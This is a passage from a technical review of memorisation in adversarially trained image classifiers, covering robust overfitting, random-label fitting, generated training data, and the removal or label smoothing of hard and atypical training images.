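Only Li and colleagues seem to have recomputed individual leave-one-out scores for robust networks, and they did so for a sample of CIFAR-100 images with one adversarial training method and one architecture. Work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to extend these scores to ImageNet or any other large dataset. Lee and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 images as a group. Song and colleagues used larger images, Yale Face photographs of 168 by 192 pixels, but they trained on only 1,900 of them and reported accuracy gaps rather than leave-one-out scores.

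Comparisons of standard and robust training should keep the architecture fixed, as Li and colleagues did, because a single component can change memorisation considerably. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) gave 10% of the images in small datasets wrong labels and trained standard networks on random subsets. They measured how far each mislabelled image changed a network's output probabilities. The changes were consistently large in networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values using the statistics of each batch, and more spread out in networks without it. Measuring the change in output probabilities could also be useful for robust networks, since it detects dependence on images that the network still misclassifies.

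Influence functions use the gradients and curvature of the loss at the final weights to estimate the effect of removing a training image, without retraining. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) applied them to standard and robust networks transferred to CIFAR-10 from another dataset. The training images that most influenced the prediction for a test image looked more like it, and more often had the same label, in the robust networks than in the standard ones. This result does not show whether robust networks depend more on individual images overall. The method also assumes that training has reached an optimum of the loss, which is doubtful for large networks.

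Full retraining is practical for small images. At the speed that Lee and colleagues report, 128 adversarially trained networks on halves of CIFAR-10 would take about four months on one processor, or a few days on a cluster. Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 networks would take about 15 years of processor time. ImageNet would take far longer, because it has more than a million images, each with many more pixels. The identity needs only training and test accuracy, so it could give the average clean and adversarial scores of a robust ImageNet network from a single training run, though it would not show which images are behind them.

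## Which training points robust models fit, and when

In the leave-one-out measurements, PGD-AT networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, which seems to contradict the prediction that odd examples are too hard for robust networks to fit. But other robust networks misclassify thousands of their training images. How many images a robust network fits depends on the training method, the budget, the network's size and the length of training.

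### Random labels

Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network with 28 layers) separately with TRADES and PGD-AT. The attack took ten steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With true labels, both methods reach almost 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With random labels, TRADES still reached nearly 100%, but PGD-AT failed to converge.

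Without regularisation, the TRADES network predicted the assigned random label for 99.80% of training images when they were unaltered and 99.55% under attack. Its test accuracy was 9.79% on unaltered images and 0.15% under attack. The gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images implies an average memorisation score of 0.90, about the highest possible when guessing gets a tenth of the labels right. A network of this size can therefore fit an arbitrary label throughout the ball around each of 50,000 images, at least as measured by a ten-step attack, so PGD-AT's failure must have a cause other than a lack of capacity.

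The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. TRADES could also fit random labels at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with true labels.

Dong and colleagues conclude that common regularisers do not significantly affect the ability to memorise random labels, but their results support this only for unaltered images. With random crops, flips and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), clean training accuracy on random labels was still 99.25%. Robust training accuracy fell to 69.62%, so the regularisers made the labels much harder to fit under attack.

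Dong and colleagues tried larger networks, a weaker attack, and different optimisers and learning rates, but none of these made PGD-AT fit random labels. Only reducing the perturbation budget worked, and PGD-AT fitted the labels at 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

Their explanation is that the gradients of PGD-AT are unstable. Let $J$ be the PGD-AT loss on one example, which is the ordinary loss $L$ at the worst altered image. Suppose that moving an image by some distance changes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights by at most $K$ times that distance. The gradient of $J$ then lies within $\epsilon K$ of the gradient on the unaltered image. Applying this at two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, gives

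$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K .$$

When the two settings are very close, the first term on the right is almost zero, but $2\epsilon K$ remains. A tiny update to the weights can move the worst altered image to a different part of the ball, where the gradient may point in a different direction. The inequality is an upper limit, so it allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen. To check, Dong and colleagues shifted the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction. The PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed much more smoothly.

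TRADES avoids the problem because its clean loss dominates early in training. For about the first 25 epochs (passes through the training data), clean training accuracy rose while robust training accuracy did not.

To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues gave PGD-AT a similar start:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ (1-\gamma)\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \gamma \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big) \Big\},$$

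with $\gamma$ rising gradually from 0 to 1. Training on random labels now converged. This is good evidence for their account, because at $\gamma = 1$ the loss is exactly that of PGD-AT. The network could fit the random labels under that loss, but training could not get there from a random start.

PGD-AT also failed to converge when 80% of the labels were random. At lower noise rates it converged, and the generalisation gap widened as the noise increased. Its failure on fully random labels is therefore weak evidence about whether it fits the few mislabelled images in a normal dataset, and it may well fit them.

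### Points that robust networks leave unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They randomised 15% of the MNIST labels and trained one network normally and another adversarially, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The standard network fitted every training label, while the robust network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised set.

The labels that the robust network failed to fit were clearly noisy ones, but it still fitted most of the noisy labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had randomised labels, of which roughly 8,100 would have been wrong. Even if all 994 errors were on wrong labels, the robust network fitted about 7,100 wrong labels. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that robust networks can memorise a large number of wrong labels.

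Sanyal and colleagues looked for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10. In the examples they show, standard training had fitted the wrong labels, but PGD-AT and TRADES had not. However, they found these images among the robust models' training errors, so the robust models could not have fitted them. The comparison therefore does not show how many mislabelled images the robust models did fit.

Their evidence on atypical images is better. They looked up the memorisation scores of CIFAR-10 training images that a standard network classified correctly but a robust one misclassified. Feldman and Zhang had estimated these scores from standard networks. The scores were higher than is usual for the class, so robust training disproportionately fails to fit images that standard networks have to memorise.

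Sanyal and colleagues also looked for effects on test accuracy. For each test image that the robust network misclassified, they examined the ten most influential training images that it also misclassified, and picked out look-alikes by eye. In the pairs they show, the two images are nearly identical and a standard network classifies both correctly. Feldman's long-tail argument predicts such pairs, but hand-picked examples cannot show how much of the drop in clean accuracy such pairs explain.

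Sanyal and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with an artificial example. They scattered circles of different sizes over a plane, gave each circle one of two labels, and trained small networks on points spread evenly over the circles. Networks trained in the standard way classified every circle correctly, but their decision boundaries ran very close to many of the circles. Adversarially trained networks left wide margins around the large circles but did not fit the small ones, which held few points.

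### Robust overfitting

The set of fitted points also changes during training. Standard networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least do not get much worse, long after they have fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust test accuracy of adversarially trained networks falls later in training, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust training accuracy kept rising.

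Robust test accuracy fell on every dataset tested. The table gives its peak and its value at the end of training. The ℓ∞ perturbation budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | ℓ∞: best / final (%) | Fall (points) | ℓ2: best / final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 / 54.4 | 6.6 | 74.8 / 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 / 48.6 | 8.2 | 71.6 / 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 / 21.4 | 6.7 | 43.2 / 37.5 | 5.7 |
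| ImageNet | 37.3 / 14.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 / 5.2 | 31.8 |

The fall is much smaller with an ℓ2 budget on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but larger on ImageNet, so the norm alone does not determine how badly a network overfits.

With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust accuracy peaked lower and declined over more epochs. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy but still lost much of it by the end of training. Several standard remedies for overfitting, including weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, did no better than early stopping, which selects the network saved at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD-AT matched the best published TRADES result, so much of the apparent progress since PGD-AT had come from choosing a better moment to stop.

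Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, the best robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. Accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs, but they saw no severe overfitting.

### Memorised labels as a cause

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the memorisation of one-hot labels, which put all the probability on a single class. Some images naturally lie close to a decision boundary, and the network should be uncertain about the worst alteration of such an image. Adversarial training with a one-hot label instead pushes the network towards near certainty, so the label acts like a noisy one even when it names the right class. Dong and colleagues argue that the network first learns the easier images and later memorises these labels, which makes it less robust on new images.

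Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting does not occur at small budgets such as 1/255, where a confident label is appropriate for nearly the whole perturbation ball. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar trend, with milder overfitting at 2/255 than at larger budgets. Second, the same images are hard for different networks. When they ranked the training images by loss under attack, the rankings from two separately trained networks had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. For two different architectures, it was 0.78. Many of the highest-loss images are hard to recognise, and some may have wrong labels.

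Both observations fit the explanation, but neither shows that memorising the hard images causes the fall. A smaller budget makes the whole task easier, and networks could agree on which images are hard for many reasons.

Dong and colleagues also tried to prevent the memorisation with temporal ensembling. For each training image, this method keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's past outputs, updated every epoch as $p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1 f_\theta(x_i)$. The training loss penalises the squared distance between this average and the network's output on the altered image. If the outputs for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden jump to high confidence.

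With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of plain PGD-AT fell 7.72 points, from 52.64% at its best to 44.92% at the end of training. With temporal ensembling, it fell 0.96 points, from a higher peak of 55.79% to 54.83%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, temporal ensembling reduced the fall from 5.90 points to 0.97. However, temporal ensembling's penalty applies to every training image, so the improvement might come from smoother outputs in general rather than from its effect on the hard images.

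Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested the hard images more directly. For each architecture, they trained 60 robust networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and used each network from the point in training when its robust accuracy peaked. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks got wrong and those that all 60 got right.

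| Architecture | All 60 wrong | All 60 right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

Larger networks consistently fail on far fewer images. Most of the images that a small network fails on must therefore contain something a robust network can learn, so bad labels cannot be the whole reason they are hard.

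Lee and Chung then built new training sets from the ResNet-18 images by taking images that every network got right and replacing up to 20% of them with images that every network got wrong. As this share increased, PGD-AT overfitted more severely and the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened. This is the strongest evidence that fitting hard images does harm, because the experiment changed how many of them were in the training set, unlike the earlier observations. It does not separate the harm of memorising hard images from the loss of the easy images they replaced, but a student network trained on the same mixtures with softer targets kept a stable robust accuracy.

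That student used adversarial distillation, which trains a network to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher network instead of one-hot labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The first was almost certain about the hard images, and its students lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training. The second was very unsure about them, and its students lost only 0.53 points. The two teachers may have differed in other ways, but the result closely matches Dong and colleagues' account of overconfident labels.

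Lee and Chung also analyse a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent the useful feature in a few of its training examples. The network first learns the feature that the other examples share. It can then reduce the high remaining loss on those few only by fitting random noise specific to them. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity to noise on new inputs. This result follows partly from the assumption that the attack during training can alter only the useful part of an input, while the attack at test time can also alter the noise.

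The images that every network gets wrong probably don't fully explain the overfitting. A WRN-28-10 has a third as many of them as a ResNet-18, yet large networks overfit about as badly. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a WRN-34-10 lost 6.31 points of robust accuracy, compared with 7.72 for the ResNet-18. More than half the training images are in the mixed group for both wide networks, and late training presumably memorises many of those too.

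### Training with generated images

If a network overfits because it runs out of new things to learn from 50,000 images, more images should help. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, using images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into pictures step by step. The generator had trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. They trained WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES for 400 epochs. Each epoch used 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated.

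The table shows the robust accuracy they measured on test images. The last column is the average number of times each generated image appeared in training, calculated from their settings.

| Generated images | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) | Appearances per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.66 | 46.47 | 9.19 | – |
| 50,000 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 6.94 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 4.90 | 140 |
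| 200,000 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 1.37 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 0.16 | 28 |
| 1 million | 64.67 | 64.50 | 0.17 | 14 |

Adding 500,000 generated images to the training data practically eliminates robust overfitting. Without generated images, robust training accuracy exceeded robust test accuracy by nearly 60 percentage points by the last epoch, which implies an average adversarial memorisation score of almost 0.6. As Wang and colleagues added images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, and both changes must have lowered the average score.

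Each original image appeared 120 times in these runs, compared with 400 times in the run without generated images, but this difference is unlikely to explain the improvement. In a longer experiment, Wang and colleagues trained for 2,400 epochs, using a pool of 20 million generated images and including 10,000 original images in each epoch. Each original image appeared about 480 times, yet robust accuracy ended within 0.04 points of its best value. Repeating the original images does not cause overfitting when they make up a fifth of each epoch and the rest come from a large and varied set.

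The best recent models are trained the same way. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal values towards those of the diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, their vision transformer reached 95.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.03% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. A WRN-34-10 trained without generated images or the extra loss term reached 84.62% and 55.27%.

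*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained a network only on generated images and showed it each image once. The network beat the previous best models, which had trained on both real and generated images. A network can therefore become highly robust without seeing any image twice.

The best current models on CIFAR-10 no longer overfit in the way that Rice and colleagues described. Networks trained adversarially on only the original 50,000 images still do, as Lee and Chung's 2026 experiments confirm. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues saw the largest falls. Huang and colleagues raised robust accuracy there with 4 million generated images, for example from 51.62% to 54.88% for one vision transformer. However, a higher final accuracy alone does not show that overfitting has stopped.

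### When robust training raises memorisation

Claims that robust models memorise more and claims that they memorise less can both be correct, because the average memorisation score depends on two quantities. One is the share of images that a network would get wrong without training on them, which is roughly its test error. The other is the share of those images that it gets right after training on them. If $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the training and test accuracies, then

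$$\text{average score} \;\approx\; \underbrace{(1 - a_{\text{test}})}_{\text{wrong without training}} \times \underbrace{\frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{1 - a_{\text{test}}}}_{\text{share of these fitted}} .$$

This assumes that training on an image never makes the network worse at classifying it. Adversarial training on a fixed dataset usually raises the first quantity, because it lowers clean test accuracy, but it can leave the second almost unchanged or reduce it sharply. The table applies the formula to clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 from Sanyal and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks and Dong and colleagues' WRN-28-10 networks.

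| Network | Training / test accuracy (%) | Wrong without training (%) | Share of these fitted (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues, standard | 99.98 / 95.25 | 4.8 | 100 | 0.047 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | 97.23 / 92.77 | 7.2 | 62 | 0.045 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, ℓ2, ε = 1.0 | 86.03 / 81.62 | 18.4 | 24 | 0.044 |
| Dong and colleagues, TRADES, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, regularised | 99.50 / 84.26 | 15.7 | 97 | 0.152 |
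| Dong and colleagues, TRADES, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, not regularised | 99.73 / 77.53 | 22.5 | 99 | 0.222 |

In Sanyal and colleagues' networks, nearly four times as many images need memorising at a budget of 1.0 as under standard training, but the network fits only about a quarter of them. These two changes almost exactly cancel, so the average score stays between 0.04 and 0.05. Dong and colleagues' TRADES networks have a similar number of images to memorise but fit nearly all of them, so their average score is three to five times as high.

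The different norms do not explain this contrast. Dong and colleagues' TRADES networks could fit even random labels with the same ℓ2 budget of 1.0 that left Sanyal and colleagues' network with 14% training error. Differences in training method, training length and regularisation are more likely causes, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say which matters most.

A larger budget can raise or lower the average score. If training continues until the network fits almost everything, a larger budget lowers test accuracy and so raises the average, as in Song and colleagues' ℓ∞ networks. Lee and colleagues found that a larger budget makes hard images even harder. If the network stops fitting those images, the average can stay level or fall.

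Lee and Chung's counts show that network size mostly affects how many hard images the network can fit. A finding that robust models ignore atypical images may therefore hold for a small network but not for a large one trained the same way.

A network memorises many of its hard images only after its robust test accuracy has peaked, so a researcher who uses early stopping will find more unfitted images and less memorisation than one who trains the same network to the end. This also explains how Lee and Chung can describe a set of images as unlearnable while Dong and colleagues blame overfitting on the memorisation of similar images. Lee and Chung's description applies at the peak, and Dong and colleagues' applies to the epochs after it.

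Generated images instead change the first quantity, because they help the network predict labels it has not seen. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies only 4.87% of unaltered test images, so even if it fits every original training image, its average clean score cannot be much above 0.05, about the same as for Sanyal and colleagues' standard network. Under AutoAttack, the limit is about 0.28, well below the 0.49 of Song and colleagues' PGD-AT network under a weaker attack.

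These limits apply when the image generator is counted as part of the training procedure. Since the generator also trained on the original images, an exact leave-one-out test would have to remove an image from both the generator's and the classifier's training data. Retraining only the classifier would miss any influence the image has through the generator's output.

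## What happens when memorised points are removed

Memorisation scores don't show whether depending on an image makes a network better or worse on other images, so researchers have tested this by removing memorised images, retraining and comparing test accuracy. Removing the images lowers accuracy in standard networks. It usually lowers clean accuracy in adversarially trained networks too, but it can raise their robust accuracy.

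### Removal under standard training

Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, about 32% of the training set. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images. They think random removal lowers accuracy less because most images are easy and contribute little.

The difference is only 0.8 points, partly because a random 32% of the training set also contains about 32% of the memorised images. If only memorised images mattered, and their contributions added up, random removal would have caused a drop of about 1.1 points. The actual drop was more than twice that, so either easy images matter too or memorised images can partly substitute for one another.

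Their CIFAR-100 experiment is more precise. They had found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly influences a test image of the same class, and they removed only the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. They trained 100 networks with and without these images. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% when the images were removed. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Almost all the benefit of memorising these training images therefore went to the test images that resemble them, as Feldman's long-tail argument predicts. Some of the pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so part of the benefit comes from how CIFAR-100 was collected.

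The same pattern appears in networks trained without labels. In *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), removing the most memorised images from an encoder's training data lowered accuracy on later classification tasks more than removing random images did. It also caused a larger drop in performance on depth estimation, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is.

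### Atypical images in adversarial training

Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, examined the same question for PGD-AT. They identified atypical test images as well as the atypical training images described earlier (about 40% of CIFAR-100). A test image counts as atypical if at least one of those training images influences it by more than 0.15 in standard networks.

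By the end of training, a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10 correctly classified nearly all the unaltered atypical training images. Under attack, the ResNet-18 classified about 80% of them correctly and the WRN-28-10 about 100%. As the networks fitted these images, clean accuracy on the atypical test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy on them stayed near 10% from the early epochs onward.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. Earlier theoretical work showed that learning to classify robustly can take many more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs. A rare subgroup has only one or a few training images, which may be enough for a model to recognise a similar test image, but not under every alteration within the budget.

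They also tested whether training on atypical images affects accuracy on typical ones. They trained networks on all the typical training images (scores below 0.02) plus none, 20% or all of the atypical images. Without atypical images, the ResNet-18 reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all of them, it reached 85% and 44%. The same effect appeared on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It did not appear in standard networks, whose accuracy on typical CIFAR-100 test images was slightly higher when training included all the atypical images.

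### The plate that looks like an apple

Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to atypical images that resemble another class more than their own. For example, one CIFAR-100 photograph of a plate looks very like the photographs of apples. A network that learns to classify anything with these features as a plate will be worse at telling plates from apples.

This should matter more for robust networks if, as they suggest, adversarial training makes networks rely on features meaningful to people. A standard network might fit an unusual plate using a tiny detail that no apple shares. A robust network can't rely on a detail that an attack can erase, so it has to attach the label "plate" to larger features, which apples may have too.

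Their evidence comes from the network's last hidden layer, which represents each image as a list of numbers. They measured the average cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists, for typical training images from different classes. In the ResNet-18, it was 0.66 without atypical images, 0.62 with 20% of them and 0.59 with all of them. In the WRN-28-10, it fell from 0.64 to 0.57. A smaller distance means that the network separates the classes less clearly. (The formula printed in the paper is for cosine similarity, which would reverse the meaning. The measure rises throughout standard training, however, so it is almost certainly a distance.)

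These distances only weakly support the explanation. They are averages over all pairs of classes, so they don't show whether the confusion is concentrated in pairs such as plates and apples. Adding atypical images also reduced the distance in standard networks at a given epoch, yet accuracy on typical images did not fall. A better test would remove only the atypical images that resemble another class and compare the result with removing an equal number of other atypical images.

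### Removing hard images

Lee and colleagues select images using their own difficulty ranking instead of existing memorisation scores. They rank images by how many errors a network makes on the unaltered version of each one during training. They use the unaltered versions because the altered ones change as the network changes.

They then removed the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images. They appear to have done this at epoch 90 of 110, shortly before the first learning-rate cut, when robust networks start to fit the hard images. The table gives the test accuracy of WRN-28-10 networks trained with PGD-AT. Robust accuracy here is measured with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack comparable to AutoAttack.

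| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

The two reduced training sets are the same size, so the difference in results must come from which images they contain. Removing hard images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

Robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the images had been removed, then declined. The effect also depends on the perturbation budget. In a comparison that removed the hardest 10% of images, robust accuracy rose by 0.76 percentage points at 8/255 and 0.68 at 4/255, but fell by 0.34 at 2/255.

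One small experiment seems to conflict with Feldman and Zhang's results. Lee and colleagues trained standard networks on 5,000 hard and 5,000 random images, then dropped the hard ones halfway through training, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Half of the training images were chosen to be hard, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing hard images from a normal dataset.

### Are hard images only memorised?

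Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising their labels. Part of their evidence is the earlier experiment in which a robust network classified the 5,000 hardest images correctly only if it had trained on them. They also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images and measured accuracy on the normal test set.

| Training method | Easiest images: clean / robust (%) | Hardest images: clean / robust (%) |
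|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.46 / – | 77.60 / – |
| PGD-AT, ε = 2/255 | 75.66 / 62.00 | 45.47 / 22.54 |
| PGD-AT, ε = 4/255 | 69.65 / 51.51 | 32.17 / 9.04 |
| PGD-AT, ε = 8/255 | 61.63 / 39.56 | 19.92 / 8.68 |

A standard network learns almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, so the hard images must contain patterns that predict the labels of new images. With PGD-AT at 8/255, those patterns are nearly useless, and robust accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that hard images contain only details specific to each image and non-robust features, which predict the label on new data but which a tiny alteration can reverse.

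Training on the hard images still gave 22.54% robust accuracy at 2/255, and even at 8/255 clean accuracy was twice the chance level, so "only" is too strong. Lee and Chung's counts for larger networks also suggest this.

In a more convincing experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images random labels and compared the final networks with others trained on the true labels or without these images.

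| The 5,000 hardest images | PGD-AT: clean / robust (%) | TRADES: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82 / 46.07 | 84.83 / 46.69 |
| Random labels | 82.31 / 45.67 | 82.11 / 46.15 |
| Removed | 85.99 / 48.81 | 84.71 / 48.78 |

Removing these images gave higher robust accuracy than keeping them with either true or random labels, and the true labels were hardly better than the random ones. The comparison between true and random labels uses the same set of images. For clean accuracy, keeping the true labels was slightly better than removing the images, and random labels were much worse than either.

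Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical model with two classes, $y = \pm 1$. A normal example has one robust feature with mean $\eta y$ and many weak features with mean $\beta\eta y$, where $\beta\eta < \epsilon < \eta$. An attack can therefore reverse the weak features but not the robust one. A hard example has the same weak features, but instead of the robust feature it has a "memorisation feature", whose mean is $\eta y$ in the training data but only $\beta\eta y$ in new data.

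With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and divides the weight between the other two:

$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}} .$$

As $n$ grows, the classifier relies more on the memorisation feature. Lee and colleagues prove that clean accuracy then rises on new hard examples and falls on normal ones, while robust accuracy falls on both.

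The proof relies on the classifier having a fixed non-zero constant term, which matters more as $w_{\text{robust}}$ shrinks. Without that term, accuracy on normal examples would not depend on $n$ at all. A more natural cause of harm is missing from their formula: an attacker could also alter the memorisation feature of a normal example. Measured in standard deviations of the classifier's output, the average margin under attack would then be

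$$(\eta - \epsilon) - \frac{n}{m}\,\epsilon ,$$

which falls as $n$ grows even without the constant term. In either version, the model assumes that hard examples have no robust feature and that the memorisation feature fails on new data. It illustrates how memorisation could do harm, but the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

### Remedies that keep the images

Since the best number of images to remove varies with the dataset and the budget, Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels. They call the method difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). It rescales the difficulties to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. An image with rescaled difficulty $s_i$ then has a target probability for its labelled class of

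$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i ,$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. For CIFAR-10, they set $\lambda = 0.5$. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, while the hardest has a target of 0.5 for its own class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine.

The table compares DPLS with removal and with ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label equally. The networks are trained with PGD-AT, and each cell gives clean and robust accuracy.

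| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT alone | 87.19 / 51.80 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 92.96 / 35.20 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44 / 52.56 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 92.68 / 40.87 |
| Equal smoothing | 86.96 / 51.99 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 92.65 / 38.44 |
| DPLS | 87.13 / 54.03 | 62.95 / 29.33 | 92.94 / 42.01 |

DPLS gave the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets and barely changed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, equal smoothing had almost the same average strength but hardly helped, so it matters which labels the method softens. On SVHN, ordinary PGD overstated the DPLS network's robustness, giving a robust accuracy of 76.53% compared with 42.01% under the stronger attack.

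Lee and colleagues' proof doesn't seem to show that smoothing in proportion to difficulty is optimal. The quantity they minimise is linear in the smoothing factors, so its minimum lies at the ends of the allowed range, where each label is softened fully or not at all. The case for DPLS therefore depends on its results.

Benign Adversarial Training (BAT), from Xu and colleagues, instead reduces the weight of images that look like another class. For each altered training image, let $q_i$ be the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class. If the image has a high memorisation score in standard networks and the network currently misclassifies it, its loss is multiplied by

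$$w_i = e^{-\alpha q_i} .$$

All other images keep a weight of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, an atypical image of a plate that the network classifies as an apple with probability 0.8 has a weight of 0.45. The weight at this setting cannot fall below 0.37, so even the most misleading images still affect training. BAT also adds a loss term that pulls typical images of the same class together in the last hidden layer and pushes different classes apart.

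The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Each cell shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD. The two PGD-AT rows are for networks saved at different points in training.

| Method | All test images (%) | Typical (%) | Atypical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, best robust accuracy | 56.9 / 27.4 | 90.6 / 59.0 | 29.5 / 7.7 |
| PGD-AT, best clean accuracy | 57.8 / 21.9 | 88.3 / 51.0 | 40.1 / 8.3 |
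| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5 / 27.3 | 92.3 / 58.8 | 36.3 / 8.7 |

BAT is about as robust as PGD-AT with early stopping and has higher clean accuracy. It keeps much of the clean accuracy on atypical images that early stopping loses. This fits the plate-and-apple explanation, since BAT gives less weight to images that the network confidently misclassifies, but the extra loss term might help for other reasons. Robust accuracy on atypical images stays below 9% in all three rows.

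### Does removal show that memorisation does harm?

A network may improve when atypical images are removed from its training set even if memorising them did not harm it. Xu and colleagues grouped the images using scores borrowed from other work, and robust networks also memorise many of the typical images, so much memorisation remains after the atypical ones are removed. Even when the training set contained no atypical images, accuracy on typical test images still fell slightly late in training.

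Early stopping seems to matter more here than removing atypical images. The early-stopped network in the last table, which trained on the full dataset, reached 59.0% robust accuracy on typical test images, while the network fully trained without atypical images reached 52%. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different learning-rate schedules, but it suggests that atypical images do little harm until the network starts to fit them.

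The choice of test images also biases the result towards showing harm. The typical test group excludes any image that an atypical training image helps by more than 0.02, but there is no equivalent rule for images that an atypical training image hurts. The fall from 92% to 85% therefore doesn't measure the net effect of the atypical images. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since standard networks showed no fall on the same test images.

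A similar problem affects the atypical test group. Standard networks classify these images correctly largely because of a rare training image, so low robust accuracy on them is unsurprising whatever the robust network has memorised. The change during training is more informative. Between the two PGD-AT rows, clean accuracy on this group rose by 10.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.6, while robust accuracy on typical images fell by 8 points. If robust overfitting also affected the atypical images, it could be hiding a small benefit from memorising the rare training images.

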